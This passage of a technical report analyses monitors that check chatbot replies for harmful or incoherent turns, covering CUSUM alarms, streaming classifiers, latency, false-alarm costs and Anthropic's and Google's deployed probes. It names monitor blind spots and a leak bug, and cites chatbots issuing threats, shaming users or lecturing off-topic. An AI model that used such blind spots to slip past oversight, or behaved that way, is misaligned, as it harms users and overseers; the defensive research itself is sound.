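Here *y*ₜ is the latest measurement, expressed as standard deviations above its normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. Normal measurements average zero, so subtracting *k* pulls the total back towards zero, while a lasting increase makes it climb.

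Suppose a service sends 50,000 replies a minute and its monitor normally flags 25 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a fault that starts in minute 3 might look like this:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 24 | 26 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 34 |
| *y* | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
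| *C* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in minute 8. A single threshold at three standard deviations, or 40 flagged replies, would still be silent.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of measurements each rule takes to raise an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single threshold at 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 |
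|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the example, a shift of one standard deviation means five extra flagged replies a minute, or one in every ten thousand replies. CUSUM would detect this shift after about 10 minutes, and the single threshold after about 44. CUSUM would suit a fault that grows slowly, like Anthropic's routing bug.

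CUSUM can miss a single bad turn. In the service-wide count, one extra flag adds 0.2 to *y*, which is less than *k*, so it barely affects the total. An operator could run CUSUM on the scores within one conversation, but a reply five standard deviations worse than normal would add only 4.5, just short of the limit. The alarm would not sound until a second bad turn, whereas a simple threshold would catch the first. The chapter notes that engineers often run CUSUM and a threshold together. They can also smooth the scores, giving recent ones more weight, as Anthropic does in one of its safety systems.

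At one measurement a minute, 465 measurements between false alarms is about eight hours. Watching only for increases and raising *h* to 8 would extend that to roughly 13 days, if the counts follow a bell curve. The delay in detecting the small shift would grow only from 10 to about 16 minutes.

After such an alarm, Xie suggests switching to a fallback, starting an audit or suspending a feature. The conformal threshold may also need recalibration, because the clean examples came from a system that has since changed.

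### Checking tokens, sentences or whole replies

The monitor's designer must first choose how much text it checks at a time. Checking sentence by sentence is a compromise between checking every token and waiting for the whole reply.

A program that judges complete replies well may fail on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to recognise harmful replies. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them complete, and 37% when it read them as they were generated. Their streaming content monitor, which learned from labels on individual words as well as whole replies, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and caught 97% of harmful ones. Averaged across its versions, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens.

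Their monitor uses a rule called *delay-k*, which stops the reply once it has flagged *k* tokens in total. As *k* rose, precision increased from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Given the mix of harmful and harmless replies in their data, the false positive rate fell from about 15% to 1.5%, which is still thirty times the 0.05% target used above.

Delay-*k* counts flags anywhere in the reply, so a good reply is more likely to trigger it if it is long. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one token in 200, at random, and *k* is 5. The chance of reaching five flags is about 5% for a 400-token reply and about 90% for a 1,600-token reply. Requiring two flags in a row would lower the chance of a false alarm in the longer reply to about 4%, although wrong flags tend to cluster in practice, which would make that figure higher.

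In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) use such a two-in-a-row rule in StreamGuard, which is designed to forecast harm before it appears. For each partial reply in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. Another model scored the 16 continuations for harm, and they trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must", although those words contain no instructions yet.

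On 813 harmful replies, StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, raised it later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of harmless replies chosen to resemble harmful ones. But 91% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about replies that go wrong later, like Grok's HBO answer.

Forecasting may help less with abrupt turns than with harmful replies. Instructions for making a weapon usually start with text that hints at what is coming, and the user's request is another clue. The text before an abrupt break looks like the start of a good reply, and its likely continuations are good, so the predicted risk could rise only after the first odd words. Stopping the reply then might still spare the user a sentence or two of incoherent text.

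*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences. It was trained on complete replies and on replies cut off at sentence boundaries. Averaged over five test sets, it detected 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless replies at some point. One of the five sets came from the same collection as SentGuard's training data, so the table also gives averages for the other four. The two Qwen3Guard models are safety filters with eight billion parameters each, twice SentGuard's size.

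| Checker | Caught within two sentences, all five sets | False positives, all five | Caught within two sentences, other four | False positives, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, by sentence | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, by token | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, built for complete replies | 77.9% | 18.5% | 84.3% | 11.8% |

On the other four sets, SentGuard caught considerably more than the token checker, with about the same false positive rate. Some of that lead comes from training on partial replies rather than from checking by sentence instead of by token. On one test set, adding partial replies to the training data raised detection within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

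The streaming content monitor, StreamGuard and SentGuard were all trained on harmful content, not incoherent replies. They might catch Gemini's threat, but their training gives no reason to expect them to flag gibberish or an unrequested lecture on South Africa. An operator could reuse their designs with new training examples, but would then have to measure the accuracy again. The operator could make these examples easily by adding sentences from other conversations after good replies, since the exact point of each break would be known.

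### The delay a user would see

How long the user waits also depends on whether the checker runs after each token, after each sentence or once on the whole reply. The 400-token reply from the earlier example takes eight seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. Yu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds for one SentGuard check, and they split the text at punctuation marks into sentences averaging only about 10 tokens. StreamGuard and similar token checkers took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so the table assumes 10 milliseconds. The table leaves out network delays and the time the model takes to read the question.

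| Scheme | First text appears | Reply complete | What the user may see of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 8.00 s | All of it |
| Whole reply, checked after streaming | 0.02 s | 8.00 s | All of it, until the service retracts it |
| Whole reply, checked before display | 8.04 s | 8.04 s | Nothing, if the check catches it |
| Each sentence, with the model pausing | 0.24 s | 9.44 s | Sentences that passed before the alarm |
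| Each sentence, while the model continues | 0.24 s | 8.04 s | Sentences that passed before the alarm |
| Each token, while the model continues | 0.03 s | 8.01 s | Tokens that passed before the alarm |

Checking each sentence while the model continues writing gives the best balance. SentGuard does this by holding each sentence in a buffer until its check finishes. Meanwhile the model writes the next sentence, so the check adds no further wait as long as it takes less time than the writing. Even with longer sentences of 25 tokens, the first text would appear after 0.54 seconds.

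Yu and colleagues simulated these schemes for replies averaging 160 tokens. Pausing after every sentence added 576 milliseconds to the total time, while checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote sentences faster than SentGuard could check them, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

A large language model is too slow to check every sentence as the reply streams. If it took one second per sentence and checked them in order, a 40-sentence reply would take over 40 seconds. The model could instead check the finished reply once, or check only the passages that a faster program had flagged.

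A buffer may not hide all of a bad reply. If SentGuard detects the problem at the second sentence, the user may already have seen the first. Delay-*k* can also reveal part of a bad reply, because the flagged tokens can be too far apart for a short buffer to hold them all. With the two-in-a-row rule, holding back one extra token hides both flagged tokens and adds 0.02 seconds of delay.

### What a monitor can do after an alarm

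| Action | When it is possible | What it needs from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the text back | Before the user sees it | A verdict within a fixed time |
| Regenerate the reply | Best before the user sees it | A likely cause, and a check on the new reply |
| Escalate to a stronger checker or a person | Before or after display | A graded score, not just yes or no |
| Stop the reply | While it streams | A reliable verdict on incomplete text |
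| Retract the reply | After display | The position of the break and a record of the reply |

Holding back text gives the service time to choose another action, but the service needs a deadline for the monitor's verdict and a rule for what to do if the verdict is late. Showing the text at the deadline keeps the chat working when the monitor is slow or broken, but leaves the user unprotected. If the service withholds the text instead, a fault in the monitor can stop the whole chatbot from working.

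Regeneration works best if the monitor can indicate a likely cause. If the cause was an unlucky random draw, the same server may well produce a good second reply. If a server's arithmetic is faulty, the request has to go to another server, and if someone has altered the system prompt, the problem will recur on every server. Li and colleagues also mention switching to another model. In the eight-second example, regenerating a complete reply doubles the wait to about 16 seconds. The service should limit attempts, because a monitor that wrongly flags an unusual but correct answer will probably flag the next version too.

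The operator can set two thresholds for escalation. A score below 0.1 might trigger regeneration immediately, and a score between 0.1 and 0.3 might send the passage to a language model for review. If that review takes 1.5 seconds and 1% of replies need it, the average wait grows by only 15 milliseconds, although each affected user waits the full 1.5 seconds. Human review takes far longer, so it suits replies already sent and faults that recur across the service.

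The monitor needs stronger evidence to stop a reply than to escalate it, because a wrong stop cuts off a good answer. If the monitor also reports where the break began, the service can keep the text before that point and have the model continue from it.

When the service retracts a reply, it should also remove that reply from the history the model receives for its next turn. If the monitor has recorded the server, the model version and the system prompt, engineers can find and withdraw other replies with the same fault.

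## What false alarms cost

When a monitor flags a good reply, the user may wait longer or get no answer, and the operator may pay for a second reply or for someone to read the conversation. Each false alarm does little harm, but abrupt incoherent turns are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them by thousands to one.

### A quiet day and a server fault

If we assume that one turn in 100,000 is bad, a service that handles ten million turns produces 100 bad ones, and a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic reports for one of its safety classifiers, the monitor also flags about 5,000 good turns. Its precision is therefore 90/5,090, or about 1.8%.

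The SentGuard filter of Yu and colleagues had an average false alarm rate of 7.41%. At that rate, the monitor flags about 741,000 good turns, and only one flag in 8,200 is correct. The average comes from safety test sets, where the rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2%. Some of these sets were designed to provoke mistakes, so ordinary chat should produce fewer false alarms.

If a server fault spoils 1% of turns, the monitor catches 90,000 of the 100,000 bad turns and, at the 0.05% false-alarm rate, flags 4,950 good ones. Its precision rises to about 95%.

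| Assumed share of bad turns | Bad turns caught | Precision at a 0.05% false positive rate | Precision at 7.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 95% | 11% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a turn is bad by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate, which here is 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800. Odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 0.018 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 18 to 1.

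The monitor can therefore be useful for detecting an outbreak even if it is unreliable on single turns. On a quiet day, 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, but the total number of flags stays near 5,090, and the server fault raises it to about 95,000. Even a fault that spoiled one turn in 10,000 would add about 810 flags, or 11 standard deviations if flags occur independently. At the 7.41% false-alarm rate, the same small fault would add about 740 flags to 741,000, which is less than one standard deviation, so ordinary variation would hide it.

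### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that a turn is bad, *C*_false the cost of acting on a good turn, and *C*_miss the cost of leaving a bad turn alone. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × *C*_miss. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

This version assumes that acting on a bad turn solves the problem completely and causes no loss of its own. If either assumption fails, *C*_miss should be the loss that acting prevents minus the loss it causes.

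On the quiet day, there are about 56 false alarms for every bad turn caught. Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if missing a bad turn does more than 56 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the 7.41% rate, a miss would have to do more than 8,200 times as much harm. During the server fault, acting on every flag is worthwhile even if a false alarm does 18 times as much harm as a miss.

The table applies the rule to three actions, with invented costs. Refusal prevents less of the loss than regeneration because the user still has no answer. Human review prevents less because the user has usually seen the reply by the time someone reviews it.

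| Action | Cost on a good turn | Net loss prevented on a bad turn | Act if *p* is above | Flag on a quiet day (1.8%) | Flag during the fault (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent regeneration | 1 | 100 | 1% | Act | Act, on a healthy server |
| Human review | 5 | 45 | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| Refusal | 20 | 80 | 20% | Don't act | Act |

The 1.8% is an average over all flags. A reply with an extreme score, such as a screen of gibberish, is much more likely to be bad than one that barely crossed the threshold. The harm from a miss also varies, since a threat to a distressed user could be far worse than an answer about the wrong sport. If refusing prevented a loss of 10,000 instead of 80, it would be justified at a 0.2% chance that the reply is bad, rather than 20%, and even a flag on a quiet day would meet that bar. This is a good reason to set separate thresholds for hostility and for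 changes of topic.

### Regeneration and delay

The main harm of silent regeneration is that the user waits longer. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied the effect of waiting on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To separate the effect of delay from that of an answer's length or difficulty, they used days when congestion slowed a particular provider. In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%.

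Most of that loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also examined 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT service. Slower replies also made those users less likely to continue, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest tenth.

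Regenerating a complete reply roughly doubles the wait. If each doubling lowers the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, 5,000 false alarms would lose about 65 follow-up questions, which seems acceptable for stopping 90 bad replies. At the 7.41% rate, the loss would be about 9,600 questions. These figures are rough because the effect was about twice as large later in a conversation, and the 16 seconds for a regenerated eight-second reply may be too short to matter on a site like compar:IA. Some users also stop because they have their answer.

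How a reply appears on the screen can matter more than how long it takes. When a model on compar:IA had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or showed the stored one almost instantly. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters also rated the instant versions less complete and more often called them incorrect. A reply held back for checking would appear after a wait, so the penalty might differ, but the result is another reason to check replies sentence by sentence and to stream any replacement at a readable pace.

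Regenerating replies takes little extra computing at a low false positive rate. Regenerating 5,000 replies in ten million adds about 0.05% to the computing needed to generate text, compared with 7.4% at the higher rate. Running the monitor on every turn can add much more. Ghassel and colleagues' small breakdown detector added 31% to the cost of a conversation.

Having a language model recheck only the flagged turns is also cheap. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a model label each first reply as a refusal or not. At that price, checking 5,090 flags would cost about $1.50, 741,000 flags about $220, and all ten million turns about $3,000. Kireyev used a batch service, which is too slow for live replies, and long conversations would cost more to check.

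### Reviewers' time

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per flag. On the quiet day, the 5,090 flags would take 85 hours to review, or 57 minutes for each bad turn found. At the 7.41% rate, the flags would take about 12,350 hours, or 137 hours for each bad turn found. Reviewers might also become careless, since nearly everything they read would be fine.

During the server fault, reviewers don't need to read all 95,000 flags. A random sample of a hundred would contain about 95 bad turns, compared with two on a quiet day, so less than two hours of reading would confirm the surge in bad turns. Reviewers use their time better by reading a sample when the number of flags jumps than by reading every flag in a quiet week.

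### Refusals, interruptions and retractions

Kireyev mainly set out to measure how refusals affect users. Because of random sampling, a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this to compare users who happened to get a refusal with similar users who got an answer. Estimates were sufficiently precise for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

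Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals. For one model, the gap was 21 points before adjusting for the prompts and 3 points afterwards, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. An operator who estimates the effect of false alarms from its own logs needs to adjust for this in a similar way.

All the prompts in Kireyev's analysis were at least slightly risky, and the models were old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Someone who asks for a recipe has less reason to expect a refusal and might react more strongly. Users who continue after a refusal may also still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

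*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a false alarm because it includes refusals of innocent requests. In the study, 480 people took on an innocent or malicious motive for a request, such as collecting classic jokes, and rated the reply. Their 3,840 ratings depended far more on whether the reply met expectations than on the motive. Flat refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial answers lowered them less than half as much, and refusals with an explanation or an alternative fell in between.

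This suggests that a monitor should keep the good part of a suspicious reply where it can, instead of replacing the whole reply with a refusal. But Zheng and colleagues' partial answers were deliberately vague and still read as finished replies. Text that stops mid-sentence may annoy people more.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 replies. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than true ones. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still well below the average of 3.38 for replies when the system never refused. When refusals were frequent, giving a reason made no significant difference. The false answers were fluent, so the result doesn't mean that people would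 prefer gibberish to a refusal.

People's overall ratings did not differ significantly between the versions that refused and the one that never did, so an occasional false alarm may do little lasting harm. Someone who reads 20 replies a day would see about one false alarm every 100 days at a rate of 0.05%, and about three every two days at 7.41%.

A monitor can also interrupt the user before the chatbot answers. Wei (2026), in *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog*, proposes a program that compares each new message with recent ones and, if they are too dissimilar, asks whether the user wants to change the subject. Wei gives no test results, but warns that setting the similarity threshold too high would cause too many clarifying questions.

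There seems to be little direct evidence on retracted replies. Retracting a good reply is probably at least as bad for the user as refusing to answer, because the user may already be reading or copying it, so retraction should require at least as high a probability that the reply is bad. One failure may be enough to lose some users: Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single episode in which the user made no progress. Missed bad turns could drive users away just as false alarms could, so this is not an argument for switching the monitor off.

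### Good replies that look like breaks

Many false alarms will come from conversations in which the user asked for an abrupt change. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) used a language model to label English conversations from three collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people try out and compare models, and ShareGPT contains chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. The table gives the percentage of conversations containing each kind of request.

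| Collection | Completely new request | Role-play | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| LMSYS | 16.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| ShareGPT | 15.7 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

The share of individual messages that make new requests matters more to a monitor. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat about tasks of their own choice. Completely new requests made up 12.5% of their messages, or about one in six excluding opening messages. Another 57% extended the previous task. The share depends heavily on how a new request is defined. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classes 40% of WildChat's user messages as new requests, but it counts a second translation request on the same theme as new.

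At the 12.5% rate, ten million turns would include 1.25 million replies to a new request. To keep its overall false positive rate at 0.05%, a monitor could wrongly flag only about 5,000 turns. Even if it made no mistakes elsewhere, it could wrongly flag at most 0.4% of the replies to new requests. If Wei's program recognised every new request, it would interrupt the user at one message in eight.

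Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of user turns in longer chats could be answered without the earlier text. To avoid flagging good replies to these turns, a program could first check whether the user has changed the subject, which *Beyond Continuity* (2026) calls topic shift detection, and if so, ignore the earlier turns when scoring the reply.

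These shares may not carry over to another service, so an operator should count topic changes in its own traffic. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the users' messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing, so the collections clearly differ. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports that 39% of conversations in the largest WildChat release begin with a template shared by at least 100 conversations.

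*WildChat* (2024) gives an example of a sharp but legitimate change of topic. A user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked for some PHP code in the next message. Good answers to these two messages would differ in both topic and tone.

False alarms are harder to avoid when a user asks for code and then discloses a crisis. A supportive reply can shift register as sharply as a threat would, so the monitor may flag it, and replacing it with a refusal could be the most harmful false alarm. But a hostile reply would also do the most harm at that point, so the operator can't simply switch the monitor off when a user is upset.

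Role-play creates a similar problem to the insulting birthday speech. Whether a cruel line is a fault depends on the request, since a user may have asked for a villain who insults them. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots and found that users often complained after companies tightened restrictions on role-play. But 665 posts, about a fifth of the total, described risky or unwanted behaviour by the chatbots, including attempts to shame the user.

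Poems can cause false alarms. One WildChat user, for example, asked for a long poem about AI. Strange images in such a poem may raise its surprisal score, and a refrain may trigger a check for repeated phrases. The request for a poem is easy to recognise, so the monitor could compare the reply with other poems instead of ordinary prose.

### Who gets the false alarms

Switching languages is normal for people who speak several. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied speakers of four languages and found that 28% to 67% of them switched language at least once in a chat. They mixed languages within a message in only 1.6% to 3.2% of cases. *Beyond Bilingual* argues that a system would disrupt normal behaviour if it fixed one language at the start and treated every later change as an error.

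Multilingual users still need protection from random language switching, which a monitor would miss if it ignored all language changes in their chats. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) found that people using an English-Spanish chatbot were most satisfied, and did best at their tasks, when it switched languages predictably.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose 2% of turns come from people who mix languages, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the good replies to them and 0.03% of the good replies to everyone else. Ten million turns would then produce about 2,000 false alarms for the first group and 2,940 for the rest. The overall rate is about 0.05%, but people who mix languages get 40% of the false alarms and are 33 times as likely to get one on any given turn.

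Dialect could have a similar effect, even though the monitor scores only the chatbot's words. If a monitor mistook a user's informal English for another language, as GlotLID did with one line, an ordinary English reply would look like a switch of language. A reply in the user's dialect might also get a higher surprisal score, because the scoring model has probably seen less text in that dialect.

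These mechanisms could plausibly make false alarms differ between groups, but they are not measured differences. The evidence on how people react is also narrow. Kireyev analysed only conversations that began in English, and Zheng and colleagues recruited only people in the United States.

To find out whether false alarms affect some groups more than others, an operator has to measure the false positive rate for each group separately. Checking a 0.05% limit would require at least 5,990 independent good replies from each group. For a language with few users, collecting that many could take months, and the operator would need reviewers who speak it to confirm that the replies are good.

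## What deployed output classifiers show

Several companies already check replies on live services and stop some of them partway through. Most of these checks look for dangerous content, not incoherence, but they suggest how little compute a monitor can use and how rarely it can interrupt people. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for its Constitutional Classifiers system.

### Anthropic's first system

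*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that keep Claude from supplying knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. One classifier checks what the user writes. The other checks Claude's reply at every token and estimates, from the text so far, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply.

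An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because its designers had put protection first. They then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. Sharma and colleagues reported a false positive rate of about 1.74% for a revised version on the same site. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase amounts to 19 conversations, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

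The designers of a coherence monitor would need their own list of harmless content, including poems, role-play, translations and sudden changes of subject. The fall from 44% suggests that such a list, together with carefully set thresholds, could make an otherwise unusable monitor tolerable.

The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. During tests of the prototype, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. Gemini's threatening message was about 75 tokens long, so a monitor with the same fault could have flagged its first words and still let the whole message through.

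### Reading the reply in context

The first output classifier evaluated Claude's reply without the user's message. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the reply together with the message while Claude is still writing. They found that this made a separate output classifier unnecessary.

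Some replies are harmful or incoherent only because of the question they answer. Grok's remarks about farm attacks, for example, would have been a reasonable answer to a question about South Africa.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, mainly because a larger model now had to process every reply. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. In their first cascade, both checks were language models. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic.

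If running the larger model on an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller first-stage model takes 0.33 units on every exchange, and the larger one adds an average of 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share in the paper. Any further large reduction had to come from that stage.

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. They estimate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

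The final system works in four steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange at every token as Claude writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange too.
3. The program combines the two scores: *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).
4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the service refuses to continue.

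Suppose the second threshold is 0, the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the reply continues and the user never notices the probe's false alarm.

In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Because the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received, the probe's threshold could be low enough to make misses less likely.

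### Comparing the versions

| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the final system needs roughly 1% extra computing. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

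The same summary describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison is shaky because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries. If a typical conversation had five queries, and flags fell on them independently, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.25% of conversations. The first figure also comes from a system with a narrower set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

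The probe made the cascade eight times cheaper to run but did not lower its refusal rate. The small differences in the last column may mean little, because the systems guarded different models at different times. The lower cost is the more useful result for a coherence monitor, because a company that can read its model's activations no longer has to spend a lot to check every token of every reply.

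### Smoothing the scores

A probe that scores every token will sometimes give a harmless one a very high score. To prevent a single token from stopping a reply, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of its last 16 scores:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose ordinary tokens score −4 and the alarm triggers when the average score of the last 16 tokens exceeds 0. One stray token with a score of 12 raises the average only to (15 × −4 + 12)/16 = −3, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If the reply turns bad and every token from then on scores 4, the average rises by 0.5 per token and passes 0 at the ninth. At 50 tokens a second, the smoothing delays the alarm by less than a fifth of a second.

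In use, the system replaces this with an exponential moving average:

*m*ₜ = (1 − *a*) *m*ₜ₋₁ + *a* *z*ₜ

The weight *a* sets how quickly old scores lose influence. The program stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. With *a* = 2/17, a common equivalent of a 16-token window, the stray token would raise the average to about −2.1, and the bad passage would trigger the alarm at its sixth token.

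Averaging over windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. That result is for weapons-related content, but a similar window should suit gibberish, which usually continues once it has started. It would suit language checks less well, because a single Thai character in an English reply is strong evidence of a fault and averaging would hide it.

The training method also handles harmful replies that begin harmlessly. Anthropic's training labels covered whole exchanges, so such a reply was labeled only "harmful". Ordinary training would push the probe to give the opening a doubtful score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error by exp(*z̄*ₜ), relative to the other tokens in the exchange. If the opening scores −4 and the harmful part scores 2, each harmful token counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much as each opening token. The probe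 can then treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. Someone training a probe on replies like Grok's HBO answer could use the same method and label only the whole reply.

### What the 0.05% figure measures

The paper reports 0.05% as a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper does not count how many of the flagged queries were dangerous. The figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting what users received.

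If nearly all traffic is harmless, a flag rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, and it would be about 0.025% if half the flags were correct. The flag rate does not limit recall in this way. Measuring recall would require searching for dangerous exchanges among the 99.95% that the system passed, and the paper reports no such search. Anthropic paid people to try to defeat the system, but this test of its resistance does not measure recall on ordinary traffic.

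Some users also get more false positives than average. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

These classifiers are trained to detect dangerous knowledge, and nothing in that training would make them flag word salad. Dangerous knowledge is probably also easier to separate from normal traffic. Most chats have nothing to do with weapons, so a probe can rule them out by subject alone. Incoherence can occur on any subject, and about one message in eight legitimately changes the subject. A coherence monitor held to a flag rate of 0.05% might therefore miss much more than Anthropic's system does.

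### Probes at other companies

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade that Google developed to detect misuse of Gemini. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the rest, roughly 8% of cases, to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's system sends even the highest probe scores to the second stage. Google's rule would suit gibberish better, since a screen of random words hardly needs a second check.

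*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Reflection AI, describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters trained to detect help with computer crime. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult collection, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text.

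A 5% limit is a hundred times Anthropic's flag rate, and a stricter limit would lower recall. The probe reduced the server's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it ran on an additional graphics processor.

Alfano and colleagues labelled each passage of a conversation separately, so the probe's score can rise at a harmful request and fall when the model refuses. For abrupt turns, similar labels would train a probe to detect where the incoherence begins.

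### Relevance, topic and language checks

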